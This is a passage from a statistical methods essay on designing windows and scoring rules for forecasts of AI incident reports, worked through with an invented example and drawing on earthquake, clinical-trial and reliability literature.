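This holds for any stream of incidents, including one that comes in clusters. To put numbers on it, the evaluator needs a distribution for the count. Let M be the cumulative expected number of reports from the start of the window to time t. If the count is Poisson with mean M, then

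P(T_k ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−M) × [1 + M + M²/2! + … + M^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

If the window in the invented example opens at the start of the third quarter, M reaches 3.6 by the end of September, and the fifth report has a 29% chance of arriving by then. By the end of December, M reaches 9 and the chance rises to 95%.

Differentiating the formula with respect to M gives the density of the waiting time. Nearly all the terms cancel in pairs, which leaves

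e^(−M) × M^(k−1) / (k−1)!

This is a gamma distribution whose mean and variance both equal k. The documentation of UncertRadio, a program for analysing radiation measurements, uses the same two distributions. The count is Poisson when a measurement has a preset length, and the length has an Erlang distribution (a gamma distribution with a whole number k) when the measurement stops at a preset count.

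### Measuring time in expected reports

The waiting time has this simple form only when time is measured by M instead of by the calendar. In the example, M takes about 114 days to rise by one in the first quarter and about 17 days in the fourth, but both periods have length 1 on the new scale. The new scale therefore compresses low-rate periods and stretches high-rate ones, as *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) explains for earthquakes.

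This follows from the random time change theorem. *Hawkes Processes* (2015) states that the rescaled incident times form a Poisson process with rate 1 if and only if the original times come from the process that M describes. The gaps between rescaled times are then independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1. According to *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026), the theorem holds for any rate that stays above zero, even one that jumps after each event, provided that no two events coincide. Incident records often break that last condition because they give only the day.

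*Smooth Neural Point Processes via B-Splines* (2026) uses the theorem to find the median wait for the next event, which is the time M takes to rise by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.693. In the invented example, multiplying 114 and 17 days by 0.693 gives the medians of 79 and 12 days mentioned earlier.

The theorem also provides a way to check a forecast. *Lecture Notes* (2018), an introduction to such processes, recommends converting the observed times with the model's M and testing whether the gaps look exponential with a mean of 1. Suppose a forecaster knows how fast use is growing but misses the disclosure rule, and so expects 1.8 and 2.7 reports in the last two quarters instead of 3.6 and 5.4. Every gap on this forecaster's scale is then half as long as it should be, so the gaps average 0.5 instead of 1.

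Each forecaster has a different M, so the scale can't serve as a neutral window unless everyone accepts one version of it. The evaluator could use the baseline's version and close the window when the baseline's expected number of reports reaches five. If the baseline includes a fixed forecast of exposure, anyone can calculate the closing date before the window opens, which makes this a calendar window with a sensible length.

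### Calendar windows

A calendar window suits decisions tied to a date, such as those about a safety team's annual budget or a law that takes effect on a known day. *The Impact of Design Misspecifications on Survival Outcomes in Cancer Clinical Trials* gives similar reasons for following patients for a fixed time. Researchers know when the final analysis will happen, can plan their resources, and can finish before time-limited funding runs out.

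However, the window may contain no incidents. In the invented example, the chance of no reports is 45% in the first quarter and 0.5% in the fourth. Seeing none would therefore be strong evidence against the fourth-quarter forecast of 5.4 reports, but only weak evidence against the first-quarter forecast.

Windows of equal length can therefore provide very different amounts of information. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* explains that the precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures, not the length of the test. A test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford HAI's yearly totals of 149, 233 and 362 incidents for 2023 to 2025, which are all large enough that this matters little. But if only one incident in 100 were severe enough to count for a forecast question, the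 expected counts would be about 1.5, 2.3 and 3.6, and the chance of a year with none would fall from 23% to 10% to 3%.

The same growth makes it hard to say when a window is half over. *Group sequential procedures* (Lan and Demets, 1989) distinguishes calendar time from information time, the share of the planned patients or events that a trial has already observed. A trial with a fixed end date has no planned number of events, so *Implementation of Group Sequential Logrank Tests in a Maximum Duration Trial* (Lan and Lachin, 1990) estimates the share from patients' exposure. By the end of June in the invented year, half the calendar time has passed, but only 31% of the use and 18% of the expected reports have occurred. Exposure is the better of the two measures available to an outsider, but it still overstates information time because it doesn't allow for the disclosure rule.

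Some statisticians would monitor rare events by the time between them instead of by counts. *Dynamic Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Time Between Events* (2025), which deals with pipeline accidents, argues that this is more efficient when most counts are zero. *Multivariate Time-Between-Events Monitoring* (2019) argues that counts always delay the detection of a change, because they must first accumulate over a fixed period. Both papers are about raising an alarm quickly, which is a different task from scoring a forecast. If the rate is constant, the dates of the incidents add no evidence about it beyond the count, but they do help when the rate changes within the window, so an evaluator who chooses a calendar window should still record them.

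The simplest way to correct for unequal information is to set each window's length by its expected count. A window with five expected reports lasts about 2.8 quarters if it starts at the beginning of the invented year, but only 1.3 quarters if it starts in the middle.

### Fixed-count windows

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane pointed out in *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945) that nobody can choose the right sample size for estimating how common a type of blood cell is without already knowing roughly how common it is. If a biologist counts 1,000 cells and the type makes up 20% of them, the estimate has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which is more precision than many purposes need. If the type makes up 1%, the standard error is 0.31 points, and the result doesn't differ significantly from an estimate of 2%.

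His solution was to stop after a fixed number of cells of the rare type, a method now called inverse sampling. *Inverse Statistical Variates* (1945), a note published in Nature a few months later, suggested that the technique could be adapted to other populations. If incidents occur at a constant rate, stopping at the k-th one gives an estimate with a relative error of about 1/√k, however long the incidents take to occur. The error is about 10% for 100 incidents and 45% for five.

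Clinical researchers use the same idea in event-driven trials, which continue until a set number of patients have had an event such as a heart attack. Zhang and Hattori (2026), in *Event‐Driven Type Design for Clinical Trials With Recurrent Events*, explain that if the researchers misjudge how often events occur, the trial runs longer or shorter but keeps its planned power. This is the best argument for fixed-count windows in AI forecasting, where nobody knows the base rate well, although the number of incidents needed to judge a forecast is a separate question.

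The guarantee fails when events are correlated. Zhang and Hattori warn that a trial can be underpowered if one patient's repeated events depend on each other. Earlier researchers compensated by multiplying the target number of events by an inflation factor. If reports of AI incidents always came in pairs, ten reports would provide only about as much information as five independent ones. An evaluator who expects clusters should raise k or count each cluster once.

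A fixed-count window has no known end date. In the invented example, a window for five reports that opens at the start of the third quarter has a 90% chance of lasting between about 50 days and just over six months. *Innovating Clinical Trials for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* suggests using projections to show investigators how uncertain the length is, which helps with planning but doesn't fix a date. *The Impact of Design Misspecifications on Survival Outcomes in Cancer Clinical Trials* says that waiting for the last few events can extend a cancer trial by years. NIST says that engineers rarely run such tests because their open-ended length makes them impractical to manage.

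Some windows will never close. If the developer withdraws the agents after the fourth report, the fifth can't arrive. This is worse than delay because it biases which cases get scored. Suppose an evaluator opens a window for each of fifty products and, after two years, scores the windows that have closed. Most of the products that became safer or were withdrawn will be missing, so forecasters who predicted those improvements will get no credit for them.

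A fixed-count window also ends sooner when reporting rises. Cumulative expected reports reach five about 1.3 quarters after the start of the third quarter, but would have taken about 2.1 quarters if r had stayed at 0.4. A forecaster who had the risk exactly right but didn't know about the disclosure rule would therefore have predicted a much longer wait or, in a calendar window, too few reports.

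Late reports can also move the end of a fixed-count window, whereas in a calendar window they change only the count. Suppose the register lists five incidents after 1 July, with the fourth on 17 September and the fifth on 20 October. In December the editors add one that happened on 2 September. The incident of 17 September is now the fifth, so the window shrinks from 111 days to 78, and the rate calculated by dividing five by the window's length rises by 42%. The evaluator can avoid this by counting incidents in order of entry, but forecasters then also have to predict when the editors will enter them. Otherwise the question needs a rule for when the order becomes final, such as 90 days after the register first lists a fifth incident.

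### Why k/T overestimates the rate

It seems natural to estimate the rate by dividing the k incidents by the exposure T that they took. This estimate is too high on average. Let the reported rate ρ be constant. T then has a gamma distribution, and the average of 1/T is

∫ (1/t) × ρ^k t^(k−1) e^(−ρt) / (k−1)! dt = ρ/(k−1)

Taking ρ/(k−1) outside the integral leaves the gamma density for k − 1 incidents, which integrates to 1. The average of k/T is therefore ρ × k/(k−1), which is 25% too high for k = 5 and 5% too high for k = 20. With k = 2 the average is double the true rate, and with k = 1 it is infinite. When k is at least 2, the estimate (k−1)/T has an average of exactly ρ.

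In the second half of the invented year, the reported rate is 0.4 per billion sessions, so five reports take 12.5 billion sessions on average. Over many such windows, 5/T would average 0.5 and 4/T would average 0.4. 5/T is too high on average because the window ends at the k-th incident, so even a window that happens to be short contains all k incidents. If the window ends at a set exposure instead, the number of incidents divided by the exposure is right on average.

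Haldane found the equivalent correction for separate trials in *On a method of estimating frequencies* (1945). If it takes n trials to see k events, the unbiased estimate of the frequency is (k−1)/(n−1). Mendo (2010), in *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling*, notes that this estimate has the smallest variance of any unbiased one. According to *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007), the bias of the uncorrected ratio can be considerable when the target count is small. For rare AI incidents n is enormous, so subtracting 1 from it makes no practical difference and the estimate becomes (k−1)/T.

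The correction matters most when an evaluator averages many short windows. In a single window with k = 5, the unbiased estimate falls below the true rate 63% of the time, but a few very high values bring its average up to the true rate. Someone who forecasts the waiting time needs no correction, since T/k is already an unbiased estimate of the average wait. If the disclosure rule takes effect halfway through the window, there is no single rate for either formula to estimate.

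Some methods give the same result whatever the stopping rule. Suppose five reports arrive in 12.5 billion sessions. A gamma-Poisson forecaster who starts from the Jeffreys prior gets a = 5.5 and b = 12.5 whether the evaluator planned to stop at five reports or at 12.5 billion sessions. The exact 95% confidence interval does depend on the plan. It is 0.13 to 0.82 reports per billion sessions if the evaluator planned to stop at five reports, and 0.13 to 0.93 if the plan was to stop at 12.5 billion sessions. An evaluator who reports intervals therefore has to record the stopping rule before the window opens.

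### Fixed-exposure windows

A fixed-exposure window removes the effect of growth in use from the comparison. The table shows what each window would contain in the invented example, with exposure in billions of sessions.

| Window | Opening at the start of quarter 1 | Opening at the start of quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar, two quarters | 10 of exposure, 2 expected reports | 22.5 of exposure, 9 expected reports |
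| Fixed-count, until five reports are expected | 2.8 quarters, 17.5 of exposure | 1.3 quarters, 12.5 of exposure |
| Fixed-exposure, 10 billion sessions | 2 quarters, 2 expected reports | 1.1 quarters, 4 expected reports |

Expected reports rise 4.5-fold between the calendar windows and twofold between the fixed-exposure windows. The disclosure rule accounts for all of that twofold rise. A fixed-exposure window can't separate better reporting from greater risk, but it does remove changes in exposure as an unknown.

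Reliability engineers often combine a fixed count with exposure. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes a plan that ends the test after a preset number of failures and rejects the equipment if the total time on test is below a threshold. An evaluator could use the same method to test whether the reported rate is higher than 0.2 per billion sessions. At that rate, the fifth report has a 5% chance of arriving within 9.85 billion sessions, so an earlier arrival would count as evidence of a higher rate. Stopping at 9.85 billion sessions and checking for at least five reports is the same test, because there are at least five reports by then only if the fifth has already arrived. Engineers have the advantage that they can shorten the wait by testing more units at once.

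The practical obstacle to using a fixed-exposure window is measuring exposure. Abraham and colleagues could use California's records of autonomous miles, so a window of, say, five million miles is feasible there. But companies report mileage only once a year, so the evaluator may learn many months late that the window has ended. For deepfakes, the GitHub index measures how many people might have the tools at a given time. It would have to be summed over time to approximate total use, and it falls as tools age even if people use them just as much.

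There is often no exposure figure for AI agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of agent-related events disclosed from 2022 to 2026, and states that they don't support estimates of failure rates. The records include failures in real use, research demonstrations and responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities. A count of sessions wouldn't be the right exposure for demonstrations, because their number depends on how many researchers are looking.

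Different measures of use can give very different end dates. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* combines numbers of users, computing volume and spending in its usage index, which rose 19-fold from 2023 to 2025. At the 2025 level, a year's worth of 2023 use would take 19 days. Leaving ChatGPT's weekly users out of the index shortens this to about 11 days. The question should therefore specify one measure, its publisher, and what happens if the publisher revises or stops the series. Developers hold most of these figures, so a developer could influence when the window closes.

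### Closing at a count or a deadline

An evaluator who wants to observe five incidents but can't wait indefinitely can close the window at the fifth report or at a deadline, whichever comes first. *On the method of pivoting the CDF for exact confidence intervals* (2014) traces this hybrid rule to a 1954 paper by the statistician Benjamin Epstein. Engineers call a test with a fixed end time "Type I censored" and one with a fixed number of failures "Type II censored". Among the hybrid plans in *A note on stochastic ordering of estimators of exponential reliability* (2011), the one most like a stream of AI incidents replaces each failed unit immediately, so failures can continue at the same rate.

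If a window for five reports opens at the start of the third quarter and the deadline is the end of the invented year, there is a 95% chance that the fifth report arrives in time. The chance would be only 47% if reporting had not improved. When the deadline comes first, the waiting time is censored, meaning the evaluator knows only that it is longer than the window. This is still evidence, because if only three reports have arrived by the deadline, a forecaster who gave the fifth a 99% chance of arriving by then was probably wrong. Dropping the case would again favour forecasters who expect frequent incidents.

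To estimate the rate from a hybrid window, the evaluator uses (k−1)/T if the window closes on the count, and the number of reports divided by the exposure if it closes on the deadline. At a constant rate, this estimate is unbiased only if the deadline is a set amount of exposure or exposure accumulates on a known schedule. If N is the number of reports that would arrive by the deadline, the two cases contribute ρ × P(N ≥ k−1) and ρ × P(N ≤ k−2) to the estimate's average, which add up to ρ. Fairbanks's *Two Sided Confidence Intervals for an Exponential Parameter from a Life Test* gives formulas for confidence intervals that depend on how many failures the test observed.

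The deadline can still arrive after very few incidents. *Parameter Estimation of Type-II Hybrid Censored Weighted Exponential Distribution* (2012) names this as a disadvantage of the rule and uses an alternative that waits for the deadline or the count, whichever comes later. A large trial of a cholesterol drug used a similar rule. According to *Fenofibrate Intervention and Event Lowering in Diabetes (FIELD) study*, follow-up had to last a median of at least five years and continue until 500 major coronary events had occurred. This works for heart attacks, which are sure to occur among thousands of patients, but for AI incidents it brings back the risk that the window never closes. *A Theory of Truncated Inverse Sampling* (2008) calls the version with an upper limit the "truly useful" one, which seems right for rare incidents.

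### Splitting a window at a reporting change

If the evaluator knows that a disclosure rule will take effect inside the window, it is better to split the window on that date and ask for a forecast of each part. In the invented example, a window over the second and third quarters has 4.8 expected reports, 1.2 before the rule and 3.6 after it. A forecaster who overestimates the early risk and underestimates the effect of the rule could get the total right by luck, but separate forecasts would reveal both errors.

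Splitting the window leaves fewer incidents in each part, and the second quarter alone has a 30% chance of having none. It can also be unclear which part an incident belongs in. If a developer discovers on 5 July an incident that happened on 20 June, the incident predates the rule, but the rule may have led to its disclosure. The evaluator can leave out a few weeks around the change, or state which incidents the rule covers and sort them accordingly.

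The evaluator should choose the split before seeing the counts. Clusters appear by chance in any Poisson record, so someone who looks for a jump afterwards will usually find one, along with a plausible policy change near it. For unexpected changes, such as a company's sudden promise to disclose more, the evaluator needs to write a rule in advance. For example, the question could state that the window will split on the date of any announced change in the register's criteria or in a named developer's disclosure policy.

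### Windows that open after an incident

People often start asking for forecasts just after an incident. If incidents are independent and the rate is constant, one incident doesn't change the chance of the next, so the window is sound as long as it excludes the incident that prompted it. Including that incident adds one to every count, so a window with two expected incidents would average three.

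Choosing the moment because the count was high causes a larger error. Suppose reports arrive at a steady average of two per quarter, and a regulator introduces a safety measure after any quarter with at least four. Those quarters average 4.5 reports, and the quarters that follow average 2. A measure with no effect would seem to have prevented more than half the incidents. Forecasters who predicted the fall would also seem perceptive, even though they had predicted only a return to the average.

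The rate may also actually change after an incident, because journalists look for similar cases, other attackers copy the method, and developers repair the flaw. A forecast of what follows a notorious incident can therefore be valuable, but its baseline should come from earlier periods that followed such incidents. The evaluator also has to define the trigger beforehand, for instance as any incident in which an agent enters three or more organisations. For a forecast of the general rate, it is safer to open windows on a regular schedule.

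### Overlapping windows

Suppose forecasters predict the number of reports in the next six months and make a new forecast every month for a year. The twelve windows cover only 17 months, and any incident in the middle seven months falls into six of the windows. A forecaster who misses one cluster in those months is penalised six times.

Two six-month windows that start a month apart share five of their six months, so if the rate is constant, their counts have a correlation of 5/6, or 0.83. The average count over twelve such windows, starting in consecutive months, is only about as precise as the average over 2.4 non-overlapping windows. An evaluator who treats the twelve as independent will find differences between forecasters much more often than the evidence warrants. The same problem affects questions that ask whether an event will happen by 2027, by 2028 and by 2030, since one event in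 2026 settles all three.

Overlapping windows show how quickly forecasters react to news, and they make the result depend less on an arbitrary starting month. The evaluator can keep these advantages by asking each month for a separate forecast for each of the next six months, instead of one six-month total. If the evaluator compares the one-month-ahead forecasts separately from the six-month-ahead ones, each comparison counts each incident only once.

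### Matching the window to the purpose

For most public questions, a calendar window whose length gives a reasonable expected count seems best, because anyone can check when it ends and it needs no data on use. An evaluator who mainly wants to rank forecasters would do better with a fixed count and a deadline. Fixed-exposure windows fit questions about risk most closely, but few kinds of AI have the records these windows require.

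| Purpose | Data required | Window | Strongest case for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing a budget, law or other dated decision | A dated incident record | Calendar | The result arrives on a known day |
| Estimating a rate to a chosen precision | A steady flow of incidents with short reporting lags | Fixed-count | Precision doesn't depend on guessing the base rate |
| Comparing risk while use grows | Prompt, consistent figures for use | Fixed-exposure | Growth in use can't pass for growth in risk |
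| Ranking forecasters within a limited time | Incident dates and a deadline | Fixed-count with a deadline | It usually collects enough incidents and always ends |
| Forecasting across a new disclosure rule | The date of the rule and the cases it covers | Split at the rule | Errors about risk and reporting can't cancel out |
| Predicting what follows a major incident | A trigger defined in advance and earlier examples | Opened by the trigger | It measures copying and extra press attention directly |
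| Seeing how forecasters respond to news | Repeated forecasts on fixed dates | Overlapping | It shows when each forecaster changed their mind |

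## Scoring probabilities, counts and waiting times

Suppose the second half of the invented year ends with nine reports in the register. Three forecasters had predicted the count with Poisson distributions whose means, 2, 4.5 and 9, match the three baselines. The differences between their scores depend on what the evaluator asked them to forecast.

For a yes/no question, the evaluator can use the Brier score or the log score. The log score works for counts too. For a Poisson forecast with mean μ and an actual count of n, it equals

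μ − n ln μ + ln n!

The ranked probability score is the usual alternative for counts. RDocumentation gives its formula as a sum over every possible count x. Each term is the squared difference between the forecast probability of x or fewer and the outcome, which is 1 if the actual count was x or fewer and 0 otherwise. The score therefore adds up the Brier scores for the questions "zero?", "one or fewer?", "two or fewer?" and so on. Lower is better for every score here.

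| Forecast mean | Brier, at least one report | Log, at least one report | Log, exact count | Ranked probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | below 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 2.03 | 0.69 |
| 4.5 | 0.0001 | 0.011 | 3.77 | 3.37 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.145 | 8.56 | 6.23 |

The count scores clearly separate the forecasters, but the yes/no scores barely do, because all three forecasters thought at least one report very likely. Even the best forecast has a log score of 2.03, since a Poisson distribution with a mean of 9 gives exactly nine reports only a 13% chance. Differences between log scores are easier to interpret, and the gap of 6.54 between the best and worst forecasts means the best gave the actual count about 690 times as much probability as the worst did.

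That gap arises entirely because the forecast of 2 did not account for the growth in use and the effect of the disclosure rule, not because of an error in the estimate of how dangerous the agents are. The share of the gap due to each omission depends on the order in which they are corrected. Correcting exposure first improves the score by 4.80, and correcting reporting then improves it by 1.74. In the opposite order, reporting accounts for 4.24 and exposure for 2.30.

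### Ranges and near misses

The ranked probability score also works for questions with ordered ranges, such as the one on health-sector incidents. The evaluator adds up the probabilities range by range instead of count by count. Suppose the ranges are 0–2, 3–5, 6–8 and nine or more, and the correct range is the last. Two forecasters each give it 20%. The first puts the remaining 80% on 6–8, and the second puts it on 0–2. Both have a log score of 1.61, but their ranked probability scores are 0.64 and 1.92, because the first forecaster put the 80% closer to the correct range.

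Because the ranked probability score gives credit for coming close, it can favor a forecaster who ruled out what happened. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) shows that a forecast gets its best score on the continuous version when the outcome falls at the forecast's median, even if the forecaster thought that value impossible. For an example with counts, suppose one forecaster gives 50% to exactly four reports and 50% to exactly fourteen, while another gives 50% to nine and 50% to twenty-nine. If nine reports arrive, the first forecaster scores 2.5 and the second scores 5. Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster wins despite having given nine reports no chance.

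Du recommends always including the log score, which depends only on the probability the forecast gave to what happened. This seems right for judging what forecasters knew. Someone who has to hire staff to investigate incidents may care more about how far the forecast was from the actual count, since planning for eight reports when nine arrive does little harm. Two strictly proper scores can also rank imperfect forecasts differently, so the evaluator should announce beforehand which one will be used for the final ranking.

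For forecasters who give only a mean and a standard deviation, RDocumentation lists the Dawid-Sebastiani score. It squares the error, measured in standard deviations, and adds twice the logarithm of the standard deviation. The three Poisson forecasts score 2.2, 6.0 and 25.2. The last score is high because the count was almost five standard deviations above that forecast's mean.

A score doesn't show what is wrong with a forecaster's distributions. Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009), in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*, therefore combine proper scores with checks of calibration (the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies). One check adapts the probability integral transform, which locates each outcome within its forecast distribution. An outcome of nine reports covers the range from 46% to 59% of the distribution with a mean of 9, and from 96% to 98% of the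 one with a mean of 4.5. Over many windows, a calibrated forecaster's outcomes should be spread evenly across the whole distribution. The forecasts are too low if outcomes bunch near the top, and the distributions are too narrow if outcomes bunch at both ends.

### Waiting times

A forecast of a waiting time is a continuous distribution, so the log score uses its density at the time of the incident. Suppose a forecaster expects reports at a constant rate of h per day and the next one arrives on day T. The score is

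h × T − ln h

If the window closes on day C without a report, the wait is censored. The score is then the survival term, h × C, which is the negative logarithm of the chance of a wait longer than C. When the expected rate changes over time, the expected number of reports by day T or C replaces h × T or h × C, and any remaining h is the rate on day T. For the k-th report, the evaluator uses the gamma density, and the survival term becomes the negative logarithm of the chance of fewer than k reports by the close.

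*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes a general rule of this kind, the censored likelihood score. The score is proper and treats every outcome outside a region of interest as a single event. Here the region is the time before the window closes.

In the third quarter of the invented year, the correct rate is about 0.039 reports a day. A forecaster who missed the disclosure rule expects half that. If the next report comes on day 10, the correct forecast scores 3.63 and the other 4.12. If a 30-day window closes with no report, the correct forecast scores 1.18 and the other 0.59, so the forecaster who expected fewer reports gets the better (lower) score, as they should.

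Dropping the windows without a report would reward forecasters for overstating the rate. About 31% of these 30-day windows have no report. In the rest, the report arrives after 12 days on average, although the true mean wait is 25 days. A forecaster scored only on windows with a report would do best by forecasting a constant rate 2.1 times the true one.

The log score has another advantage for waiting times. Du shows that a smooth change of scale doesn't affect how forecasters compare under the log score, so the wait can be measured in days, weeks or billions of sessions. Under the other scores Du considers, a change of scale can change which forecast scores better.

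### Separating forecasts of risk from forecasts of use

The forecast of 2 combined a rate of 0.2 reports per billion sessions with an exposure of 10 billion sessions. The evaluator can judge these parts separately if forecasters submit both before the window opens. Once the actual exposure of 22.5 billion is known, the evaluator multiplies it by the stated rate, which raises the forecast from 2 to 4.5 and improves its log score from 8.56 to 3.77. This removes the error about use from the score but not the error about reporting, because the stated rate is the reported rate, λ × r.

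For the log score, the separation is exact. The probability of an exposure E and a count n together is the probability of E multiplied by the probability of n given E. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−ln P(E, n) = −ln P(E) − ln P(n given E)

The first term scores the forecast of use, and the second scores the forecast of reported incidents per unit of use. A company's sales staff might be good at forecasting use, while a security researcher might be better at forecasting the rate of reported incidents.

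The second term is proper if forecasters state in advance what they expect at each possible level of exposure. A single rate may not be enough. If new users are less careful than experienced ones, the rate per session rises as use grows, and an honest forecaster needs to be able to state a higher rate for high exposure.

Exposure can also depend on the incidents. Suppose developers withdraw the agents at the first reported incident. The evaluator asks forecasters for an incident rate, uses the actual exposure to calculate the chance of at least one report, and applies the Brier score. Exposure is then short because an incident happened, so the true rate gives the incident too low a chance. If the evaluator waits long enough for an incident to be almost certain, the true rate has an expected Brier score of 1/3, while twice the true rate has a better expected score of 1/5.

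The log score of a Poisson count avoids this problem. Ignoring terms that are the same for every forecaster, it equals ρE − n ln ρ, where ρ is the stated rate, E is the exposure and n is the number of reports. A forecaster minimizes its expected value by setting ρ to the expected number of reports divided by the expected exposure. If the true rate is constant, this ratio equals it, even if use stops at an incident. An evaluator who expects developers to react to incidents should therefore use the log score for the conditional forecast, or score the dates of the incidents directly.

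### Very small probabilities

*Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) examines events with a probability of about one in 1,000, chosen to resemble an estimate for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, made days before one struck in 2009. At such low probabilities, the Brier and log scores differ sharply because the Brier score depends on the absolute error and the log score on the relative error.

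The table shows how much worse than an honest 0.1% each forecast scores on average when 0.1% is the true probability.

| Stated probability | Extra Brier score | Extra log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | Unlimited |
| 0.033% | 0.0000004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.4% | 0.000009 | 0.0016 |
| 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |

When an event's true probability is 0.1%, the Brier score penalizes a forecast of zero less, on average, than a forecast of 0.4%. The differences are also so small that errors on more common events outweigh them. Saying 60% instead of a correct 50% on one ordinary question adds 0.01 to a forecaster's total expected penalty, as much as saying zero instead of a correct 0.1% on 10,000 questions. An evaluator who averages both kinds of question together will learn almost nothing about the forecaster's judgement of catastrophes.

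The log score heavily penalizes forecasters who give a very low probability to an incident that then happens. If they gave it zero, their total becomes infinite, however good their other forecasts were. This may be fair to someone who meant "impossible", but many zeros come from rounding. The evaluator can prevent zeros by setting a minimum probability before forecasting begins. With a minimum of one in a million, a forecaster who gave that minimum receives a penalty of 13.8 (using natural logarithms) if an incident happens.

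The log score doesn't always favour erring towards high probabilities, though. For rare events, overstating the probability fourfold worsens the average score as much as understating it about thirteenfold, so smaller understatements do less damage than a fourfold overstatement.

### When forecasters bet against each other

Earthquake researchers have also ranked forecasts with the parimutuel gambling score, which treats each probability as a bet. A forecaster who gave probability p receives p/p̄ − 1 if the event happens and (1 − p)/(1 − p̄) − 1 if it doesn't, where p̄ is the average forecast. The rewards add up to zero across forecasters. Researchers liked the score because it needs no separate reference model and lets forecasters skip regions.

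Serafini and colleagues prove that the score is proper only when two forecasters compete directly. With three or more, or when each forecaster plays separately against a common reference, it can favour the wrong one. The expected reward is

(p − p̄) × (q − p̄) / (p̄ × (1 − p̄))

where q is the true probability. If the average forecast is too high, both brackets are negative for anyone below the average, so a low forecast can earn more than an accurate one. Suppose the true probability is 0.1% and the reference says 0.5%. An honest forecaster earns 0.00134 per event on average, someone who says a third of the true probability earns 0.00146, and someone who says zero earns 0.00150.

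To see how often this would matter, Serafini and colleagues considered 10,000 regions, or "bins", each with the same chance of an earthquake. One forecast was 0.1% and the other a third of that. The evaluator preferred one only if a confidence interval for the expected score difference excluded zero. The gambling score used a reference forecast of 0.5%.

| True probability | Score | Right forecast preferred | No preference | Wrong forecast preferred |
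|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Brier | 20.8% | 79.1% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | Log | 30.3% | 69.6% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | Gambling, against the reference | Almost never | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.033% | Brier | 15.5% | 84.5% | Almost never |
| 0.033% | Log | 15.5% | 84.5% | Almost never |

The proper scores were usually inconclusive, because even 10,000 bins contain only about ten earthquakes under one forecast and three under the other. They almost never ranked the wrong forecast higher, whereas the gambling score did so a third of the time when 0.1% was correct.

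A forecasting site that pays out a shared pot could have the same flaw, especially if most users overestimate a frightening but rare kind of incident. Subtracting a fixed baseline's Brier or log score is harmless, because forecasters' own forecasts don't affect the baseline's score.

### False skill from a changing base rate

Evaluators often convert scores into a skill score, which *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines as the gain in accuracy over a baseline, as a share of the total possible gain. For the Brier score, skill is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by the baseline's. Skill is 100% for a perfect forecaster and 0% for one who only matches the baseline.

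Suppose an incident has a 5% chance in each window of one period and a 50% chance in each window of the next, with equally many windows in both. The evaluator combines the periods and uses the overall frequency, 27.5%, as the baseline, which has an expected Brier score of 0.275 × 0.725, or 0.199. A forecaster who says 5% throughout the first period and 50% throughout the second has an expected score of (0.0475 + 0.25)/2, or 0.149. The forecaster therefore has a skill score of 25% relative to the baseline, despite being unable to tell one window from another within either period.

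*Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) illustrates the problem with two imaginary islands where nobody can predict the weather beyond its long-run distribution. The average temperature is above zero on one island and equally far below zero on the other. Hamill and Juras drew forecasts at random from each island's own distribution and scored them on whether the temperature would be above zero. The combined skill score rose as the two averages moved further apart. For example, if the averages are one standard deviation above and below zero, forecasters who state the exact long-run chances, 84% and 16%, have a combined skill score of 47%. Hamill and Juras's conference abstract, *Overestimating Forecast Skill Through Improper Application of Verification Metrics*, identifies this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears within each group.

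The effect is also large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of US forecasts of more than 5 millimetres of precipitation in a day, using the equitable threat score, which measures correct yes/no predictions beyond those expected by chance. The score was about 0.415 when they combined the whole country, but about 0.28 when they scored areas with similar rainfall frequencies separately and averaged the results.

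Hamill and Juras suggest comparing forecasts within groups that have similar base rates. In the invented case, the evaluator uses a baseline of 5% in the first period and 50% in the second, and the false skill disappears. But a combined score still gives the second period most of the weight, because incidents there are harder to predict. A forecaster who halves the baseline's Brier score in one period and matches it in the other has a combined skill of 42% if the improvement is in the second period, but only 8% if it is in the first. They also suggest calculating the skill in each group and averaging the results, which gives 25% in both cases.

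Averaging skill scores is risky when there are few forecasts. With a single forecast in the first period, a 5% baseline has a Brier score of 0.9025 if the incident happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't. Dividing by that score gives 361 times as much weight to the outcome with no incident, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 5% maximizes their expected skill score by forecasting about 0.015%. It is safer to divide by the baseline's expected score, 0.0475, or to report the plain score difference for each period.

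The same caution applies when forecasters choose which questions to answer. Serafini and colleagues suggest that average Brier scores can be used to compare forecasts for different sets of bins. The average measures closeness to a perfect forecast, but an honest forecaster who answers only questions with a 5% chance will average 0.0475, and an equally honest one who answers only questions with a 50% chance will average 0.25. The difference between these averages doesn't show which forecaster is better informed.

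AI forecasters may not know beforehand that the chance will rise to 50%, whereas the islanders know their climate. Someone who foresees the rise deserves credit, at least for forecasting reports. The baseline for each period should therefore use only what people could have known when they made their forecasts. Hamill and Juras also suggest first running the baseline through the whole calculation to check that it has zero skill.

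### Scoring only the disasters

After a disaster, people tend to ask who predicted it. The L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, and in 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. As Lerch and colleagues recount, Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. If people examine only the cases where a disaster happened, a forecaster who correctly gave it a one in 1,000 chance will always look bad.

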